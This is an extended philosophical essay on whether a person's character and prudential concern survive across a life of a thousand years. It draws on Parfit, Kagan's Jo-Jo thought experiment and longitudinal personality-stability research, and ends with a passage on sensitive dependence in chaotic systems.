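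Schechtman offers another safeguard. In *Empathic access* (2001), she argues that both continuity theories and narrative theories overlook a relation she calls empathic access. Roughly, the later person can still feel her way into what the earlier one felt and wanted, and has some sympathy for it. If the official at 400 can still feel the anger she had at 40, and lets it count when she drafts a rule, her younger self has some influence on her. If she finds her younger self merely embarrassing, she has lost this relation, however good her reasons for changing were at each step. But empathic access can fade in stages too. At 1,040 she might sympathise fully with herself at 900 and not at all with herself at 40.

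### Who judges the steps

The later self is a poor judge of whether a change was faithful to her character, because the change has shaped her judgement. For example, someone who has been through a cult's training usually approves of it. The earlier self is not a much better judge, because she lacks the experience that gave the later self her reasons.

A person can also be wrong about her current character. *Backsliding and Bad Faith* distinguishes how someone thinks of herself from how the world appears to her. A parent normally thinks of herself as one and also notices what a parent would notice. The paper includes self-deception and aspiration among the cases in which the two do not match. At 300, the woman might sincerely think of herself as the champion of ordinary people but see the people in the waiting room only as a queue.

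Other people may notice this sooner than she does, but the globe suggests a limit to their help. Two arrows carried along the same route keep the same angle to each other. In the same way, a companion who had shared her whole life could find her unchanged because he had changed with her. Someone who had lived differently would judge her from a standpoint shaped by that different life.

The best reply is to judge each step without using either end of the life as the standard. A step is faithful if the change came about through the woman's own reasons, without deception or tampering, and she would still have gone ahead had she understood her motives. This test rules out the blow to the head and the cult, and it would rule out the official's reforms if their real motive was her convenience, but it cannot rule out a long series of honest mistakes.

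Asking whether the woman of 40 would accept the woman of 1,040 may not settle the matter, because the answer may depend on how she learns about her later self. Similarly, we can't compare the directions of two distant arrows on a curved surface without choosing a route between them. The woman of 40 would reject the official of 400 if shown her without explanation. She might come to agree if taken through the reasons one at a time, but by then she would no longer have the character we were asking about.

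### Authentic and unchanged

A character can change and still be authentic, and staying the same does not make it authentic. If a device in the woman's brain silently corrected any movement away from her values at 40, she would still quarrel with officials at 1,040, but no argument or experience could have led her to stop. She would resemble her younger self much more than the official does, but her own reasons would play no part in keeping her that way. Another woman who reconsidered her quarrels every century, and decided each time that she was right, would have a character that was both authentic and unchanged.

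Horrobin's dissertation on life extension, *On Being a Person Through Time* (2008), treats persons as processes rather than fixed substances and disputes the "fixity" of character in Williams's argument. If a person is a process, we should not expect her to have an unaltered core. But Horrobin thinks a drive to continue underlies this process. He finds the same drive in all living things, so it cannot make a character belong to one person rather than another.

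The woman's way of taking each step could stay the same, such as her habit of checking official accounts, her refusal to be hurried or the weight she gives to the person in front of her. In Egan's geometry, the rule for moving the arrow stays the same while the arrow turns. If her way of changing her mind were equally constant, her character would have lasted in an important sense, even if all her opinions and attachments were new. Similarly, More counts the project of transforming oneself as a connection in its own right.

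But a person's way of deciding is also part of her character, and experience can change it. The woman might have excellent reasons to conclude that she does better when she trusts the assessors than when she checks their work. She would then decide her next step by a different rule, which could give her reasons to adopt yet another.

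## Whether to care about a self thousands of years away

Even if the woman of 40 accepts a theory of identity on which she will still be alive at 1,040, she may wonder why she should care what happens to her then. People care about their own futures in a way they don't care about anyone else's. They dread their own operations and look forward to their own holidays. Philosophers call this prudential concern, and it is the first point on which the four positions disagree. If survival is all that matters, the woman has as much reason to care about her life at 1,040 as about next week, but she may have much less if Parfit is right that connectedness also matters.

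### Jo-Jo

In *What Does It Mean to Die?*, a lecture at Yale, Kagan (2007) imagines living to 969, like Methuselah. His friends start calling him Jo-Jo when he is about 200, and by 250 everyone does. By 400 he has forgotten that he was ever Shelly and remembers nothing of growing up in Chicago. He has given up philosophy for organic chemistry, which does not interest him at all today. Today he is kind and cares about the downtrodden, but at 300 his compassion starts to fade, and by 500 he is cruel and completely self-absorbed. Kagan stipulates that he changes as gradually as people do now, so on the psychological view Jo-Jo at 969 is Kagan. He accepts this and says, "It's me, but so what?"

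Kagan concludes that when he wants to survive, he wants the later person to be like him as well as to be him. He is even inclined to think that being like him is enough. He imagines that people are souls, and that every midnight God destroys each soul and replaces it with a new one that has the same beliefs, goals and fears. In that case he would die tonight, but he says he would not mind, because somebody with his personality would be around tomorrow.

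But similarity alone can hardly be enough. Few people would be less afraid of dying tonight if they knew that an exact counterpart would wake up tomorrow on the twin Earth that Chandler describes in *Parfit on Division*. Kagan also requires the future person to be similar to him "in the right way", which presumably means that the later personality must come from the earlier one.

Fischer replies to Kagan in an essay for Big Questions Online. At 64, Fischer remembers nothing of being four, yet he thinks the four-year-old had reason to care about the man he would become. His values at 64 are also very different from those he had at 13 or 21. Some people go through sudden religious or political conversions, and nobody would say they have no reason to care about their lives afterward. Fischer sees no relevant difference between these cases and Jo-Jo's, so he thinks that Kagan should care about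 Jo-Jo and that he himself should care about his own life in six thousand years.

This argument is effective against anyone who thinks concern requires shared memories or values, but less so against Kagan. A four-year-old has few settled values to abandon by 64, and most of the change in between is growth. A boy of 13 has more to lose, but he and the man he becomes usually still share a temperament, a family and some memories of school, while Jo-Jo has almost nothing in common with Kagan. Fischer therefore needs to show that the reason for concern does not shrink as more is lost, and examples from ordinary lives are not enough because nobody in them loses everything.

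### Knowing what you will become

A reader named David pointed out another difference in a comment on Fischer's essay. Kagan tells us exactly how he will change, but in ordinary life nobody learns this in advance. At 22, David expected to change somewhat by 28 but did not know how. If someone had convinced him that by 28 he would no longer care about the downtrodden, he would have dreaded it and thought of his later self very differently.

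Fischer accepts the difference and thinks it supports his argument. Kagan's audience recoils because it knows of a specific change for the worse. Someone who lived for thousands of years would know, as we do, that their values would change, but not that the change would be for the worse. So our reaction to Jo-Jo doesn't show that nobody should care about their remote future.

Fischer is right that the case does not generalise so easily, but not knowing how one will change is less reassuring in a long life than in a short one. A man of 22 can expect to keep most of his values until 28, so he has little to fear from changes he cannot predict. If the woman knows that she will replace nearly all her values by the age of 1,040, she should expect to lose the ones she most admires, because most of the characters she might end up with would seem worse to her than her own. She can be more confident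 if she expects to change for reasons she would respect, though she has no guarantee.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggests a way to separate two things that trouble people about Jo-Jo, his strangeness and his bad character. Parfit thinks that the value to him of his relation to a later person depends both on how connected they are and on whether he thinks that person's features are good or bad. If a hypnotist removed his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, he would lose many connections but be better off. To test whether strangeness alone makes us indifferent, we can imagine a Jo-Jo who is just as unlike Kagan but is a generous and much-loved chemist. Many people would be happier with that prospect, so part of Kagan's "so what?" seems to be disapproval. But we can be glad that this chemist will exist without expecting to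 feel his toothache ourselves.

### Caring less as connections weaken

Parfit uses the name "Requirement of Equal Concern" for the principle that a rational person cares equally about all parts of their future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings in a year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could predict them equally well. Parfit grants, for the sake of argument, that it is irrational to care less about a pain merely because it is further off. But he thinks a person has two grounds for concern about their future, connectedness and continuity, and connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods. He argues that it cannot be irrational to care less when one of these grounds holds to a lesser degree.

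Parfit argues that connectedness matters by describing cases of continuity without it. Suppose that in two days you will remember only what happens to you tomorrow. You will still have continuity of memory, but most people would hate to lose their other memories. You could also stop loving everyone you now love without any break in continuity.

Defenders of equal concern reply that every part of a person's future is equally part of that future. Parfit agrees but thinks the point is trivial. He returns to his comparison with kinship, saying that even the birds outside his window are his relatives in a broad sense, but they could not demand the same inheritance as his children.

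Parfit's argument is weaker on another point. He had earlier relied on a general rule that it is not irrational to think an important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. Kagan objected that this begged the question, since an opponent may hold that connectedness is an exception to the rule. Parfit accepted the objection. He now asks us to consider a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, and says that nobody can defensibly call it irrational to care less about the later one. This gives readers who do think it irrational little reason to change their minds.

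Chandler also points out that Parfit argues that people may care less about their distant futures, not that they must. If Parfit is right, Kagan can be indifferent to Jo-Jo and Fischer can care about his life in six thousand years, and neither of them is irrational.

### Discounting by date and by connectedness

Discounting means caring less about later events at a steady rate. Discounting by connectedness is easy to mistake for discounting by date, because connections usually fade with time. Suppose two women of 40 each expect a day of pain. One discounts by date, at 1 per cent for each year of delay. The other discounts by connectedness, and loses only 0.1 per cent of her connections in a normal year, but in 30 years an illness will destroy half of those she has left. The table gives each woman's present concern about the pain as a share of the concern she would have if it came today.

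| Years until the pain | Discount by date | Discount by connectedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 29 | 75% | 97% |
| 31 | 73% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 18% |

The illness makes no difference to the first woman's concern, because she discounts by date. The second woman cares half as much about a pain just after the illness as about one just before it. The first woman has almost no concern about a pain a thousand years away, while the second keeps nearly a fifth of hers. The two columns would be identical if the second woman had no illness and her connections faded at exactly 1 per cent a year.

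Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that Parfit's kind of discount is irrational because real connections fade at different rates. When some fade quickly and others slowly, a person minds a delay more if it is close than if it is far off. In Ahmed's deliberately exaggerated example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she thinks a unit on Thursday is worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday she thinks a Thursday unit is worth only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 units on each day, so her own choices have made her worse off on both.

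The argument assumes that Alice cares the same amount every day about well-being at a given distance in the future. Gustafsson and Kosonen question this in *Prudential Longtermism*. If she knows on Monday that she will lose many memories on Thursday and few before then, she may reasonably care more on Monday about Wednesday than she will care on Wednesday about Friday. This reply works for someone who expects an unusual loss, but a woman who forgets at the same pace every day would still be open to Ahmed's trades. Parfit could reply that her weakening connections give her partly different interests on Monday and Tuesday, and that she can protect herself by binding herself in advance, as his young Russian did.

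Many people do seem to discount in roughly Parfit's way. *Putting your money where your self is* found that people who felt closer to themselves ten years in the future discounted later rewards less and saved more money. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* found that people who thought extreme life extension was likely also felt more overlap with their very distant selves. These findings are correlations, and they concern what people care about rather than what they have reason to care about.

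### Whether concern runs out

Parfit does not explain how to combine the two grounds for concern, and the choice of method matters greatly over a thousand years. One method, which Ahmed considers, gives each ground a share of the total. If the woman gives half to continuity and half to connectedness, and her connections fade at 2 per cent a year, her concern falls to 75 per cent for herself in 34 years and 53 per cent for herself in 137 years. It never falls below 50 per cent, because her continuity remains complete.

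Gustafsson and Kosonen prefer to multiply the strengths of the links between one year and the next. If a person keeps a fraction *w* of her mind each year, the coming years count for *w*, *w*², *w*³ and so on. If they are all equally good, an endless life is worth *w*/(1 − *w*) years of full concern to her now. If *w* is 98 per cent, that is 49 years. She would value another 45 years of life as much as 29 years of full concern and another 500 years as much as 49, and living for ever would add practically nothing more. If she instead kept half her mind every century, the limit would be about 144 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that her later years could still matter more if her life kept getting better fast enough.

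Chandler asks why the ground for concern that does not diminish should not dominate for as long as it holds at all. Parfit said he knew of no argument that either relation matters more, but he described them as two separate reasons for concern, which makes the first method more natural. On that method, the woman of 40 may care less about her life at 1,040 than about next week, but she still has a substantial reason to care about it.

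In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002), Walter Glannon argues that a greatly extended life would be undesirable. He doubts that the later person would be the same one, and he thinks a much longer life would weaken the connections between past- and future-oriented mental states, and with them the grounds for prudential concern. In *A Response to Walter Glannon* (2002), Harris summarises the central claim this way: a longer biological life would not bring a correspondingly longer psychological life.

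The claim about concern could be true even if the woman lives to 1,040 as the same person. But it does not show that the longer life is undesirable, because having little reason to want her tenth century is not a reason to avoid it. Even if we multiply the links, another 500 years are worth far more to her at 40 than another 45. She will also care about the later years when they are close, just as Belshaw's Max expects to.

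Jan Schloendorn made a similar case in *Making the Case for Human Life Extension* (2006). He argues that being alive is good for a living person and not being alive is good for nobody, so anyone who expects to live on happily is rationally required to want to stay alive. He considers the objection that future experiences matter less to us the further off they are, until their value is negligible, and replies that this overlooks some of our reasons for concern and some of the kinds of concern they support. He accepts that a theory like Parfit's may weaken our concern for the future and will change its quality, but argues that this is no objection to wanting to live for ever.

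### Pain, projects and self-respect

Schloendorn's answer suggests asking what the woman is worried about. She may worry that she will be in pain at age 1,040, that nobody will carry on the work she values, or that she will have become someone she would despise. A complete change of character affects each worry differently.

Kagan asks whether he should want to live as Jo-Jo. It is much harder to say "so what?" if the question is whether he should worry that torturers will seize Jo-Jo on his 969th birthday. Chandler discusses a related case, in which Gregory cares only about his own pleasures and pains. A surgeon is about to replace his entire psychology with Napoleon's, and torturers will then torment the resulting man for days before killing him. Parfit thinks there is no answer to whether that man will be Gregory, and that sharing a brain with him is not in itself a reason for Gregory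 to fear his pain. Chandler replies that Gregory has every reason to be frightened if it is unsettled whether the pain will be his. The woman's case is clearer, because nothing breaks her continuity, and on almost every theory except Lewis's the pain at 1,040 will be hers.

Chandler gives another example against tying concern about pain to connectedness. In ten years, Cynthia will have 2.9 million of a possible 3.7 million connections with her present self. A machine records her today and will build an exact replica of her as she is now, also in ten years, which will begin with all 3.7 million. If her concern followed her connections, Cynthia should now care more about the replica's headaches in its first week than about her own that same week. Chandler finds this decidedly odd, and most people would probably agree.

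Parfit takes seriously a more radical view, the Extreme Claim, which holds that if a person's identity consists only of physical and psychological relations, nobody has any special reason to care about their own future. He found no argument that either refuted or established it. He said he had become less concerned about his own future but would still be greatly distressed to learn that he would be in great pain. The Extreme Claim would also remove the woman's special reason to fear pain tomorrow, so it gives her no reason to treat a distant century differently from next week.

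Even if she may care less about a remote pain, it may still be wrong for her to cause it. Parfit's example is a boy who starts smoking although he knows that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. Parfit does not think we can always call this irrational, but he thinks it is morally wrong, because a risk that would be wrong to impose on someone else is also wrong to impose on one's own future self. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* describes his two grounds for this. The boy makes the world worse by increasing the suffering in it, or he fails in a special duty to himself, like the duties people have to their families or clients. On either ground, it would be wrong for the woman of 40 to secure a pleasant decade by making her tenth century of life miserable.

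A person's concern for their projects does not have to be concern for themselves. In one of Parfit's cases, a man will soon die on Earth, but his replica on Mars loves his wife and will raise his children and finish his book. This consoles him a little, though he is sure the replica is someone else. Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they will continue the projects and relationships that give his life meaning now. On this view, the woman has a strong reason to care about being alive at 50, since she still has half of her town's history to write. She has much less reason to care about being alive at 1,040, when the town no longer interests her. Her wish for someone to write the history can survive any change in her character, but a local society with an endowment could fulfil it as well as she could. These projects are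 the source of what Williams called categorical desires, which may be why he and Kagan both find little to want in a remote life.

The wish to remain someone she can respect is the one most closely tied to character. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust about our dread of losing the friends we love, which grows worse when we realise that one day we will not even mind having lost them. The woman might feel this about her brother. She could avoid this without staying the same, since she could change a great deal and still be someone her 40-year-old self would admire. But if she became like Jo-Jo, she would have nothing left to hope for in this respect.

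But she would probably not be indifferent to that prospect. David said that he would have lived in dread of losing his compassion, and people do not usually feel that way about a stranger who will turn out to be heartless. If the woman learned that she would be cruel at 1,040, she might feel ashamed in advance and try to prevent it by making promises or choosing her friends carefully. If she reacted like this, she would still care about the remote person as herself, even though she can't stand that person. Her concern would give her a reason to act at 40, and the strength of that reason would depend on how likely the change is and on whether anything she does now will still have an effect after a thousand years.

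## How stable character is in the lives we know

Whether the woman of 40 should worry about becoming cruel by 1,040 depends partly on how stable people's characters are. Nobody has lived long enough to show this directly, but psychologists have tested the same people repeatedly over decades. Most of these studies concern personality traits, lasting patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. Many psychologists sort them into the "Big Five": openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).

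### Changing places and changing together

If everyone in a class becomes calmer by the same amount, the average changes, but the calmest student is still the calmest. If half the class becomes calmer and the other half more anxious, the average may stay the same while many students change places. Psychologists use the term "rank-order stability" for how well people keep their places in a group. To measure it, they test a group twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the earlier scores are no guide to the later ones.

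A group's average on a trait can shift while its members also change rank. The 244 medical students in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* became more agreeable by an average of 0.72 standard deviations over six years. A student who began in the middle and changed by that amount would have ended up more agreeable than about 76 per cent of the original group. The correlation between the students' first and last scores was only 0.50, so their ranking also changed a good deal.

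*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 test-retest correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to an interval of 6.7 years between tests. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and it levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means that the more sociable of two people has about a 77 per cent chance of still being the more sociable one at the second test. At 0.31 the chance is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

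Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) with 189 samples and 178,503 people, and found that stability rose little after about age 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) note in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* that researchers also disagree about whether stability declines in old age. On any of these accounts, personality is at or near its most stable by age 40.

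On average, people become more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic as they age. Orth, Krauss and Back combined data on 37,247 people and found that narcissism also declines, by 0.28 to 0.55 standard deviations between the ages of 8 and 77, depending on the kind of narcissism. Kagan's Jo-Jo, who grows crueller and more self-absorbed with time, goes against the usual trend. The size of the trend is disputed. A 2006 meta-analysis estimated that conscientiousness rises by about half a standard deviation between 30 and 70, but Schimmack could not find the predicted pattern in large, nationally representative samples (*The Black Box of Meta-Analysis*, 2019).

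### Fifty years and sixty-three years

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,795 people who described themselves at about 16, in a 1960 survey of American high-school students, and again 50 years later. The correlations between their earlier and later scores on ten traits ranged from 0.09 for impulsiveness to 0.34 for "culture", a taste for refined and beautiful things, with an average of 0.23.

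Some of the apparent change is noise, because people answer the same questionnaire a little differently from one week to the next. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, random error accounts for about three quarters of the differences between people on behavioural tests of risk-taking, and for about 40 per cent on questionnaires about willingness to take risks. When Damian and colleagues corrected for this noise, their average correlation rose to 0.31.

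The average scores moved by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly towards what psychologists call maturity. People in their sixties described themselves as much calmer, more considerate and more responsible than they had at 16. The researchers also counted how many traits had changed in each person by too much to be noise. About 98 per cent of people had changed on at least one of the ten traits and 59 per cent on four or more, but only 0.2 per cent had changed on all ten. On any single trait, about 60 per cent showed no reliable change.

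Damian and colleagues also compared each person's pattern of traits, such as being more tidy than sociable, at the two ages. The average match was 0.37, but randomly paired strangers scored 0.25 because most people share the same general pattern. With that common pattern removed, the average match was 0.17 between people and their younger selves and 0.01 between strangers, so people had kept some of their individual pattern over the 50 years, but not much.

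Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, covered an even longer interval and found less stability. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, such as perseverance and conscientiousness, using one question for each. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the six characteristics showed a significant positive correlation between the two ages, and the highest was 0.12. A more complex model, which allowed for each group's rating habits, gave correlations of 0.26 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the figure for conscientiousness fell just short of statistical significance.

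Damian and colleagues object that single questions are crude measures and that the raters were different people at each age. The second objection seems more serious to me. Even at 77, participants' self-ratings correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by people who knew them well. A teacher's rating from 1950 could hardly correlate more strongly with a pensioner's self-rating, even if the pensioner had not changed at all. The teachers were not necessarily careless. In *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence*, teachers' ratings were steadier over time than pupils' ratings of themselves.

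Both studies began with adolescents, whose traits are still unsettled. Harris and colleagues mention a group of men who took a personality test in middle age and again 30 years later, when they were 77 on average. The correlations between their earlier and later scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 across 13 scales. The woman is 40, so this group is a better guide to her next few decades, although only 99 of the original 281 men took the second test.

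### Zero or a floor

Correlations between earlier and later personality scores get smaller as the time between tests gets longer. For a life of a thousand years, it matters whether they eventually reach zero. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) showed that two different curves fitted a set of adult correlations averaging about 0.65. One curve continued down to zero, and the other levelled off at about 0.55.

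Fraley and Roberts built a model to find out what could keep the correlation between people's earlier and later scores on a trait from falling to zero. In the model, a person's trait each year depends on the trait the year before, her surroundings, a constant cause and chance. Her surroundings also depend on her, as when a sociable woman finds sociable friends, who keep her sociable. Fraley and Roberts then removed one influence at a time. Without chance, people's ranking on the trait never changed. Without the mutual influence of people and surroundings, the correlations fell faster. Without the constant cause, they fell to zero. In this model, choosing congenial company slows the loss of a trait but cannot stop it. Only a constant cause can stop it, because it sets a level to which the person keeps returning.

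A simpler model shows how much a fixed component of character matters over long periods. Suppose chance changes people a little every year, and the correlation between their scores on a trait from one year to the next is 0.97. After *t* years the correlation is 0.97^*t*, which is 0.22 after 50 years and almost zero after 500. Now suppose that a fixed component, such as a lasting effect of genes, accounts for 30 per cent of the variance between people, and only the rest changes at that rate. The correlation after *t* years is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.97^*t*, which is 0.45 after 50 years and levels off at 0.30 by 500.

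We could easily tell the two cases apart if we knew the yearly rate, but we have to estimate it from the same data. A trait with no fixed component and a yearly correlation of 0.984 would also fall to a correlation of 0.45 after 50 years. The table compares this trait with the one that has a floor, and with one whose "fixed" component fades by 0.2 per cent a year.

| Years between tests | No floor, 0.984 a year | Permanent floor of 0.30 | "Floor" fading by 0.2% a year |
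|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 500 | under 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 800 | under 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Over the first 50 years, the correlations for traits with and without a permanent floor never differ by more than about 0.05. The average correlation in Damian and colleagues' study of nearly 1,800 people was uncertain by about plus or minus 0.04. The fading floor is even harder to distinguish from the permanent one, and no realistic study of a single lifetime could do so reliably. Two tests can never distinguish these possibilities, because they give only one correlation, which curves of every kind can fit. Fraley and Roberts ask for at least three tests and preferably many more, and *Open SOEP* (2019), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, argues that even three are too few to separate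 a lasting trait from a passing state.

Even so, there is some evidence that the correlation between early and later personality stops falling before it reaches zero, at least over a lifetime. Fraley and Roberts reanalysed data on 50,207 people and found that the correlation between neuroticism in infancy and at later ages fell quickly, then levelled off at about 0.20 to 0.30. Their model fitted the data better when it included a constant cause. They estimated that correlations for people first tested in adolescence would level off at about 0.20 before correcting for measurement error. Their data covered intervals of at most 30 years, but in a study published 14 years later, Damian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 over 50 years.

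Short-term data also suggest that the loss of stability slows down. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021) combines some small early studies into a correlation of 0.96 over one year. At a constant rate of loss, the correlation would be about 0.65 after ten years and 0.13 after fifty, well below the corrected figure of 0.31 that Damian and colleagues found. The early studies were too small and too different from theirs to be strong evidence, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if the correlation had a floor.

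The height of any such floor is unclear. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, estimated that stable influences account for 83 per cent of the differences in personality traits once noise is removed, compared with about half for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood. Schimmack later doubted this estimate. The model implies that correlations reach their floor quickly and should be the same after 20 years as after ten. According to Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), an American survey did not fit this prediction, so the model probably overestimates the stable share.

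### Values and life stories

Traits are only part of character. McAdams and Olson (2009) treat them as one of three layers of personality, along with a person's goals and values and the story she tells about her life. The woman might score as orderly and quarrelsome on a trait questionnaire at both 40 and 90, but the results would not show that she had abandoned her history of the town and stopped speaking to her brother. Yet Williams was thinking of such projects when he wrote about character, and More ranked values and projects above everything else.

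Psychologists know less about how long values last. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* covers two groups of Germans, one of which was about 28 years old on average in 1999. The correlations between tests three and a half years apart were about 0.54 to 0.69 for four broad kinds of value, including openness to change and concern for others. Roberts and DelVecchio's average for traits at age 30 was 0.64 over nearly twice as long an interval. Values may therefore be less stable than traits, or just harder to measure.

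Life stories may be more stable than one would expect. *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span* reports a study in which people told the story of their whole lives, and researchers looked for themes such as achievement and closeness to others. How strongly these themes featured, relative to other people's stories, did not become systematically less stable as the interval lengthened from four to eight to twelve years. We would expect this if the stability of a person's way of telling her life never fell below a certain level, but twelve years is a short time over which to test that.

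### What people expect and what they mind

People probably underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little. The researchers called this the end of history illusion.

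The finding bears on Fischer's exchange with his reader David about whether people know that their values will change. They may accept this in general, but each thinks their own changes are nearly over. If the woman makes the same mistake at 40, 140 and 240, each time she will plan for a later self she expects to be much like her. A gap between the past change people report and the future change they predict could also arise because they exaggerate how much they have changed, but the figures from Damian and colleagues suggest that large changes over a lifetime are real.

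People also see some changes as more important to identity than others. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) ran five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider essential to who someone is. Participants considered moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, the most essential. Memories mattered less, though those of emotional events and of one's own life mattered more than other memories. Perception mattered about as little as physical features. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) later asked about patients with three diseases of the nervous system. Those with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, seemed less like themselves than those with Alzheimer's disease. Changes in moral character affected these judgements most, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

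These studies do not settle which theory of identity is true, because the participants may have been judging similarity of character rather than identity. But the results help explain the reaction to Jo-Jo, since his loss of compassion probably repels people most. They also suggest that the woman could forget her whole first century and still seem much the same to people who knew her, as long as she kept her kindness and principles.

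### Memory, novelty and long life

Edelman (2018), a psychologist, gives memory a much larger role. In *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*, he argues that a person cannot have all three things in the title, at least as he defines them. By identity he means the accumulated memories of a person's life, intact except for ordinary forgetting. By immortality he means a life many times longer than people live now, though not necessarily an endless one. By happiness he means the passing joy of discovering something new, rather than satisfaction with life as a whole.

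His argument begins with evolution. Creatures that can predict what will happen do better, and in a complicated world they have to keep exploring to predict well. Happiness evolved to reward exploration, and it has to fade, because a creature that stayed content after one success would stop exploring. So reliving old pleasures soon loses its appeal, and a long, happy life needs a continual supply of new experiences. But memory is finite, so at some point new memories will displace old ones. Because a person's memories partly make her who she is, she will then lose part of her identity. She can avoid this by giving up novelty, and with it joy, or by dying before her memory is full.

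Edelman considers a larger memory as a remedy, but argues that memories piling up without limit would transform a person anyway, as Parfit's everlasting beings change over time. He also discusses people who can recall almost every day of their lives. Tests on 20 of them found that they were unusually open to absorbing, self-altering experiences, so a vast memory may not keep a person the same.

The weakest point in Edelman's argument is its definition of identity. He accepts that the argument does not apply to someone who is content with an identity that changes. Most of the views in the earlier sections allow identity to change, and people's judgements about dementia suggest that losing memories is less of a threat than he supposes. He also ties happiness closely to novelty, while Fischer would say that good music can give joy many times. But the conflict remains for someone who wants to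 keep all her memories. The woman would face it within a thousand years if her memory filled up in that time, though Edelman does not estimate how long that would take.

### From 80 years to 800

Average personality change cannot continue indefinitely at the rate psychologists have measured. On Damian and colleagues' scale for a mature personality, the average score rose from 0.49 at age 16 to 0.85 about 50 years later, out of a maximum of 1. Another 50 years at that rate would take the average above the maximum. The change must slow down or reverse, but nobody has been able to observe where it would stop in people who do not age.

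The stability of adults is also hard to project onto much longer lives. Traits may have become steadier in these studies because people had lived more years, because their brains had changed, or because many had settled into careers, marriages and neighbourhoods and their circumstances had stopped changing. If circumstances are the main reason, a woman who changes profession and city every century might be as changeable at 500 as she was at 25.

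The same uncertainty affects the floor. Fraley and Roberts note that their model makes the same predictions whether the constant cause lies in the person or in her surroundings. A language, a social class or a set of family expectations may stay the same for 50 years, but hardly for 800. Even a cause within the person could be changing too slowly for anyone to have noticed, like the fading floor in the table.

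Rare events are another problem. Suppose a person has a 1 in 500 chance each year of going through an upheaval that could remake their character, such as a war or a religious conversion. About 10 per cent of people would go through at least one in 50 years, too few to have much effect on a study's averages, but about 80 per cent would in 800 years. The studies may also miss some of the people who have changed most. Harris and colleagues excluded participants with dementia, and in both of the longest studies the people who took part again had been rather more dependable or calmer in adolescence than those who did not.

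Even if the correlation between people's early and later traits levelled off at 0.30 and never fell further, their early differences would only weakly predict their later ones. A woman who is more quarrelsome than her neighbour at 40 would have about a 60 per cent chance of being the more quarrelsome of the two at 840, and the same chance at 8,040, if they both lived that long.

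## What small differences do to a character over a very long time

Suppose again that a machine duplicates the woman at 40, and that one of the two misses a train on their first morning apart. By age 1,040 they could still have much the same character, or they could be as different as strangers. The outcome depends on whether differences between lives shrink, persist or grow, and all three can happen in systems much simpler than a person.

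### Sensitive dependence

A system shows sensitive dependence if two nearly identical starting states grow far apart. After a time *t*, the gap is roughly the starting gap multiplied by e^(λ*t*), until it is as wide as the system allows. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the gap grows. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks.

As a simple example, we can take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and keep repeating the step. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225. If we start instead from 0.3000000001, which is one ten-billionth larger, the two sequences are still within about 0.0001 of each other after 20 steps. After 30 steps the gap can be more than 0.1, and after about 33 the sequences no longer resemble each other.

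This happens because any such *x* is the square of the sine of some angle, and each step doubles the angle. A small gap between two angles therefore doubles at each step, so λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Thirty-three doublings multiply a gap by 8.6 billion. Measuring the starting number more accurately helps very little. Two starting numbers that differed by one part in a hundred billion billion would still diverge after about 66 steps.

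A small change to the rule can reverse the result. If we multiply by 2.5 instead of 4, sequences that start from 0.3 and 0.5 are both within 0.01 of 0.6 after four steps. They keep getting closer to it, so the starting number soon makes almost no difference.

Nobody has measured λ for human character, and it may be negative for some traits and positive for others. But if the differences between the two women doubled every decade, a difference of one part in a thousand would reach full size in about a century, and a difference of one part in ten billion in about 330 years. Nobody would notice the smaller difference within an ordinary lifetime, but by 1,040 it would matter as much as the larger one.

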